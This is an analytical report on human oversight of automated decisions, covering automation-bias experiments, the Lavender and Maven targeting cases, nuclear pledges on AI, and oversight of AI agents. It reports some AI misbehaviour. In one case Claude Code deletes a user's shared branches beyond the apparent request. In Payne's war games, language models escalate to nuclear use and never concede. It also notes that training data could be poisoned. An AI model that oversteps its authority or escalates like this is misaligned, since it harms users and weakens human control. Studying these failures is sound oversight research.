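For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as well tested or still in training.

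People least familiar with AI changed their answer after an AI recommendation 19 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge makes them better at judging when to rely on it.

But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and these participants had good reason to doubt themselves, since in the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than guessing. The curve measures how much people rely on AI, and only indirectly how often it misleads them.

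In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

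Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description made little difference to civilians.

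The cadets did much better than the students with the NASA aid, who followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. The order of events may explain much of the difference. The students were busy with a joystick when the aid told them what to do, whereas the cadets had examined the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

The experiment is limited because its cadets were volunteers identifying pictures and its civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. It also could not detect omission errors or show that training caused the cadets' better performance. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 is about 519). This suggests that the 516 include trials in which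 the AI agreed with the cadet, so cadets who kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer who resists bad advice can still do harm by overruling good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved the result when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better.

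The comparison was with the better of people or AI working alone, so the result does not show that AI made people perform worse than they would have without it. But it is a problem for anyone who defends human review as a way to reduce errors. The experiments tested systems from 2024 or earlier. As AI improves, it will probably outperform people at more tasks, and combining the two led to losses on tasks where AI was better.

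A short calculation shows why a good machine is hard to improve by review. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she does more harm than good once she overrules more than 5.6 per cent of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, that limit drops to about 0.5 per cent.

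The formula treats all errors as equal, which is wrong for weapons. If attacking a civilian is ten times as bad as letting a legitimate target go, the limit for the more accurate machine rises from about 0.5 to about 5 per cent. A cautious reviewer could then be worth having even if she lowered the targeting system's overall accuracy, but only if she does catch errors.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that human oversight generally fails to protect people from harmful algorithms, and that requiring it makes matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable program can adopt it on the assumption that an official will catch its mistakes, then avoid accountability for any harm it causes.

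The Polish job centres, where clerks almost always accepted the computer's category, fit this description well. The West Point experiment suggests that Green's premise is too general, because trained people with the evidence in front of them caught most errors. His second point still holds, because an agency can claim the benefit of human review without checking whether its reviewers are more like the cadets or the clerks. The agency should probably have to test its reviewers before relying on them.

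### Lavender

The most detailed allegation that military approval became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported the allegation in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 (Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*). According to the text on Progressive Hub, his sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

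The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims.

One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The army did not require officers to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence, although it reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of the machine's identifications were wrong.

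If these figures are accurate, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 seconds), or 26 eight-hour days. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the list would have wrongly included 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the list changed over time.

Confirming that a target was male could catch few of these errors. It might reveal that a woman was using a militant's phone, but not that Lavender had wrongly classified a man as a militant. The army had enough staff time for a more careful review, though its officers may not have had better information to consult. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for a hundred officers.

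According to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, the Israeli army did not deny that Lavender existed. It disputed the account of the human role, saying that the computer's data was only advisory and that people still made the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Both accounts could accurately describe the same procedure, since a person who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

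Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required before an attack.

If they are right, the officers may have been faithfully applying their commanders' rule, and automation bias would be the wrong explanation. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has exercised human judgment about the list as a whole, but not about any person on it. How long officers typically spent on each target is still disputed, and the army has not published records that would settle the question.

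### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help planners find and rank targets. People familiar with the operations told Bloomberg that Maven was also using Anthropic's Claude (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

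American commanders have consistently said that humans decide. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI did the initial screening of data, which let human analysts concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He would not name the tools or their suppliers.

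The campaign moved much faster than earlier ones. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and about 2,000 in the first four days. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI and the law of war at Utrecht University, noted that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit that many, according to *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) in the Bulgarian business publication Banker. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days.

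None of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a decision. Planners could have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and several people could have reviewed targets at the same time. Speed also has benefits. According to the Washington Institute article by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, AI cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

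On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site in 2026.

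In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some people at Central Command expected the software to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

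In the terms of the cockpit experiments, this was an omission error, because the computer raised no warning and people took that to mean the intelligence was sound. It was also a shared error, because another officer looking at the same database would have seen the same military site. The analyst in 2019 had done what a human check is supposed to do, but the information never reached the people choosing targets.

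According to the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicates a fault in its software. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and the feature has reportedly already found some anomalies. If software is connected to all the relevant records, it may well be better than a hurried officer at comparing thousands of them.

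The officials' account suggests that at Minab the time saved by AI screening went mostly into attacking more targets sooner, although Hawkins's argument that it leaves people more time for verification is reasonable in principle. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told *Newsweek* that the military was using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed with victory. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that other former officials said the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

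The Pentagon had not released its full investigation when Bloomberg's findings appeared in September. It had also declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Public reporting does not show how long officers spent on each target, what they saw when they approved one, or how many of the system's suggestions they rejected. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Cooper's "final decisions" were closer to the cadets' judgments or to a 20-second check.

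### The moral crumple zone

When a system with a human supervisor fails, the supervisor is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

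*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has already caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to death. One death occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

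The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The driver bears some responsibility, because she could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and she alone faced a criminal conviction. An officer who had 20 seconds and a name, but no access to the intelligence, would be a clearer example of Elish's point, because even perfect attention would not have revealed most of the errors.

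The same thing could happen with Minab. The leaked findings criticise staff, perhaps fairly, for relying too much on Maven. Those staff presumably did not set the pace of the campaign, cut the civilian-protection teams or leave the analyst's note in a separate system. An inquiry that examines only their conduct will miss the people whose decisions made the error likely.

### What a reviewer needs

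A reviewer has real control only if they could plausibly reach a different decision and have it take effect. The experiments and failures suggest that this requires time, independent information, authority to refuse, feedback and a manageable workload.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Ten seconds was enough for most cadets to compare the shape of an aircraft with a guide, but it is not nearly enough to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether a walled compound has become a school. A fixed minimum for every decision would therefore be too long for some and far too short for others. A better rule would allow enough time for the checks that could reveal an error.

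Independent information has to come from a source that does not share the machine's mistake. At Minab, recent satellite images would have met that test, unlike a second copy of the database. It also helps if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as the cadets did. This takes time because the person repeats part of the machine's work, so an organisation that bought the machine to save labour will be tempted to drop the step.

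A reviewer with time and good information still needs the authority to refuse in practice. The Polish clerks had formal authority, but they feared trouble with their supervisors if they used it. Two signs of real authority are that refusing takes no more explanation than approving, and that a refusal stops the action instead of sending the case to a colleague who will approve it.

Feedback is often the hardest to provide. The cadets learned immediately after each practice round whether they had been right, whereas an officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. Very reliable machines make this worse, because reviewers who see almost only correct outputs get little practice at recognising wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when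 its accuracy varied.

An organisation can give its reviewers the practice they lack, and measure how well they perform, by planting errors in training exercises. It needs to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50 to about 90 per cent.

Workload determines whether the other conditions still hold when people are busy. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for a hundred times as many. Workers who approve the actions of software agents all day face a similar problem.

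A more careful review seems to have been feasible in Iran. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax. Checking each one independently for ten minutes would take 50 to 83 hours a day, which is 7 to 11 people working eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets on the first day would have required 21 people. Ten minutes is enough time to spot a football pitch in a recent photograph, though not to settle every hard case.

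## Pledges to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, 2018–2026

A president responding to a missile warning would find it hard to review the decision carefully, and he could not recall his missiles after launching them. Governments have mostly addressed this with promises. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that leading states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea.

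### The wording of the pledges

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review made nearly the same promise in October, but used the phrase "in the loop" and specified decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including termination matters because a president also has to be able to stop a nuclear war.

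The table sorts the main texts by the part of a launch in which they require a human. "Assumed" means the text takes it for granted that a person makes the decision.

| Text | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French paper, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Assumed | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Assumed | Yes, for "critical" actions |
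| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumed | Yes |
| US report to the 2026 NPT conference | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| French report to the 2026 NPT conference | Recalls the 2022 paper | Recalls the 2022 paper | Recalls the 2022 paper |
| Russian report to the 2026 NPT conference | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the President's decisions and for carrying them out. It drops the earlier policy's words "all actions critical to", though the Arms Control Association treats it as reaffirming that policy. Without "critical", officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it minor. But the new text does not clearly require a human for each action, so a government could argue that one officer somewhere in the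 warning process is enough.

Section 1638 says American policy is that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the President's decisions. This is weaker than section 224, the 1987 missile defence law, which forbids agencies to fund systems that fire without a human decision. Section 1638 also doesn't cover the warnings the President would rely on.

The Biden–Xi statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording, but it was unclear whether any talks would follow. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says that humans should bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, but it does not explain which systems are relevant.

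Russia stated in a 2026 report that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in an unofficial translation. The report mentions strict oversight by the country's top leaders, so the statement probably covers the launch decision itself. However, a decisive human role may not mean that humans are required at every step, and the statement describes current practice without promising to continue it. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear power to endorse it.

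### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 most of the world's governments tried to turn these separate promises into a common expectation. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3). The resolution, which is not legally binding, also urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies.

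The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six of them among the opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. The resolution's preamble cites pledges by four of these nine states, the United States, Britain, France and China.

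RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised their reasons in January 2026. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command systems, and China made a similar argument. Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear powers run those systems and how much they disclose.

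The Western objection has some basis. The preamble mentions benefits of AI only for nuclear disarmament and its verification, and a government can sincerely want both a president to make the decision and better software to watch for missiles. But the resolution does not forbid such software; it calls for human control over command systems "including those that integrate" AI. RSIS suggests that the opponents feared even a non-binding text would create expectations about their conduct. This seems a better explanation for their opposition because, unlike their own pledges, the resolution calls on them to put their promises into practice and report on the results.

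The United States objected more directly to a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar version in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection would apply to almost any international rule on the subject, even one with extensive language on the benefits of AI.

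### The Shenzhen meetings, November 2026

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

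No text of this agreement appears to exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In the sentence Rediff quotes, Xinhua does not mention military operations or say that Trump agreed.

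If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, because it extends to conventional operations. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who watches a system and can stop it is involved in what it does, so a human on the loop might satisfy the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

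Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November. The text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. It does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the leaders set no time frame for the talks and made no arms-control commitments. The dialogue could cover AI in warning systems, but the declaration does not require it to.

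The United States and China had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A working channel might be more useful in a false alarm than another declaration, if officials on each side could quickly explain what their systems were doing.

### How a false assessment could reach the President

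A president can personally make a launch decision based on warnings and options that AI produced. Neither the Biden–Xi statement nor section 1638 addresses this.

Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network found that official and expert writing in the United States, China and Russia favours AI for early warning and for helping commanders decide. Russian sources also mention using it to plan retaliation. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces her comparison. How far each country has gone is largely secret. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, though work on protecting nuclear communications from hackers continued.

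The following false alarm is invented, but each step uses AI for something that its supporters have suggested.

1. During a crisis, explosions along a gas pipeline heat the ground near an enemy missile field. A program that interprets satellite images has seen thousands of simulated launches but few real ones. It labels the explosions as four missile launches.
2. A second program combines reports from many sources. The enemy has sent submarines to sea and moved mobile missiles out of their bases. Together with the four "launches", this produces an estimate of 96 per cent that an attack is under way.
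3. About 15 minutes after the first alert, the radars should see the missiles, and they see nothing. But the program allows for new weapons that fly below the radars' view, so it lowers its estimate only to 91 per cent.
4. Duty officers confer. Every command post shows the same figure because all of them run the same program.
5. A planning program ranks the President's options by how many American missiles would survive. Waiting comes last.
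6. The President has about seven minutes. He chooses the first option, and the missile crews verify his order and turn their keys.

A person made the decision and other people carried it out, so this launch would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and section 1638. The government could even argue that it had kept the 2022 pledge, since officers discussed the warning before it reached the President.

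The officers who dismissed the June 1980 alert could see that their screens were inconsistent, but in the invented case the error is consistent and looks the same everywhere. The radars still provide an independent check, but the program explains away their result before anyone sees it. A safer design would show the officers the empty radar screen separately and let them call the radar crew.

AI could also reduce false alarms. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the argument that software would mistake fewer harmless signals for missiles, and miss fewer real missiles, because it can process far more data than people can. Earlier detection would also give leaders more time to think.

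How far a president should trust such a system depends on the circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it always detects a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the daily chance of attack were one in a million in calm times, only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. In a crisis that raised the daily chance to one in 1,000, about 99 per cent would be real. But this assumes a crisis does not cause extra false alarms. If submarine movements and exercises also raised the false-alarm rate to one day in 1,000, only about half of alarms would be real.

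Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate in calm times but have hardly any crises to estimate the other rate. RSIS similarly says that a system may do well in simulations but struggle in real operations because there is so little real data. It adds that an adversary could corrupt the training data to make the software ignore certain threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis.

The Soviet Union had an early version of this problem with VRYAN, a computer program it used to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a declassified American review, report that Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. Its results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. People kept control of the weapons throughout, but the program's findings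 reflected the officials' own suspicions.

Adding an officer to check the software may not help much because of automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz cite warnings about this bias in the nuclear setting from as early as 2018. They worry that the next person in Stanislav Petrov's position might simply trust the machine.

### The case for automated retaliation

A few writers would go further and let a machine order nuclear retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, whose title refers to the Soviet system Perimeter, that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might believe it could destroy the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation, and be tempted to try. They wrote that the United States might therefore need "an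 automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

This addresses the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, since an enemy might kill the only person entitled to give the order. Supporters could also cite Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich's argument for Perimeter, that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is uncertain.

Critics answer that automated systems fail. Schwartz and Horowitz list several examples, including the flight-control software behind fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. An enemy could also hack the system even if it were offline, as the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

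War games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics suggest that governments might exploit such a weakness. Many players who could attack their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

The danger of an automated system depends heavily on what triggers it. One that fired on warning could turn the pipeline explosions into a war, with nobody in Petrov's position to stop it. One that required nuclear explosions before firing, as Perimeter did, would avoid most false alarms, but its sensors and communications would have to survive the attack. Communications that sturdy could instead connect the surviving leaders and submarines, which would remove much of the reason for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz also favour strengthening the ability to retaliate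 after an attack, according to a summary of a later article of theirs by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

### An automated threat against Estonia

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to frighten an opponent into giving way. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. In theory, handing the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable because the leader can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

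Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 British citizens in September 2023. Everyone first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. Half then read that he threatened a nuclear attack and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the missiles or aircraft.

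People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than readers of the other version did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version.

In a harder test in February 2024, the researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision and surveyed another 1,060 citizens. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

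In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions of the threat. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in each, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates for a machine, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. With so few MPs, chance may also have contributed. The MPs did not find the automated threat more credible, which is how the theory proposed that automation would work.

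The experiment gives some reason to fear that automated threats would work a little better than ordinary ones. It cannot show how a cabinet would behave in a real crisis, when it could consult advisers and allies. Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, a certainty that a real government would rarely have. They do not recommend building such systems. They also found that explicit nuclear threats of either kind increased the British public's support for military spending.

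### Language models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention, which it did not have to follow.

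Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or took any other nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from a feature that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only the player whose choice was replaced was told about the accident, so the opponent had to guess whether the attack was intended.

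Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

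The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. However, Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His models also had reasons to escalate that a real adviser might not. The instructions gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return, and nobody would die if a model chose badly. The results come from only 21 games, played by three models under one set of instructions.

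They are still relevant to the pledges, because a government could use a language model to draft a president's options while leaving the choice to him. Officials who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline might have concluded that it was cautious, but every decision to launch on warning has a deadline. A model that never considers a concession could also give the president only attacks and threats to choose from.

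### What an adversary could observe

States can check some arms-control promises from a distance, because satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port, but software is far harder to check. The Observer Research Foundation reports that non-nuclear states worry that it is difficult to establish how far nuclear powers have integrated AI. Although Perimeter had bunkers, sensors and command rockets, the West learned most of what it knows about the system from people who had worked on it and talked after the Cold War.

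An adversary could read published doctrine and budgets, and might learn from contracts which companies supply warning software. It could watch exercises and estimate how quickly orders move, although a fast response might come from automation or well-trained crews. Spies or defectors could reveal more. None of this would establish what an officer sees during an alert or how often he disagrees with the computer. Even if a government let inspectors examine its code, it could install a different version after they left.

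The same secrecy makes it harder for a leader to threaten automated launch credibly, because he must convince his opponent that he really has given up control. According to Fakti.bg, Schwartz and Horowitz think he might therefore bluff, since uncertainty about whether the system exists could be enough to make an adversary back down. They propose an international ban on automated nuclear launch, which would turn the informal understanding between the United States and China into a legal obligation.

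A ban would be easiest to check at the launch stage. Inspectors could, in principle, confirm that a missile cannot leave its silo until two people turn their keys, a step that Perimeter could reportedly bypass. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the launch decision, since few want to give up power to a machine. Neither safeguard applies to the software that interprets satellite images or ranks a president's options. A government can automate that work without changing anything inspectors would see at the silo or making the president feel he has lost authority.

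## Human oversight of AI agents, 2023–2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks with software tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may take hundreds of actions in one task, so a person who wanted to control them all would have to make hundreds of decisions, whereas a president who orders a nuclear launch makes one. Most of the actions are harmless, but a few could delete a company's data or break into someone else's computers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on agent design, argues that developers can choose how much an agent does unsupervised, and that even a very capable agent can be built to wait for permission.

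### Four places for a human decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on his own machine. A person could have stepped in at four points.

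| Where a person decides | What happens to the branches | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent waits, and the user sees the command before losing anything. | The user still reads requests after approving dozens of them. |
| Approving risky classes of action | The agent edits files freely but waits before deleting anything shared. | Someone listed deletion as risky. |
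| Supervising with power to stop | The agent starts deleting, and the user can interrupt it. | The user is watching at that moment. |
| Authorising training or release | Managers at the developer decide whether to sell an agent that oversteps like this. | Tests reveal the behaviour beforehand. |

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is in the loop, while someone who supervises the agent is on the loop. Managers who authorise a release are in the loop for that much larger decision, but they never see the user's branches. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly calls for supervision.

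Users can combine these arrangements. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets software review the agent's actions when he writes code. When the agent comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each comment himself.

### What users do with approval requests

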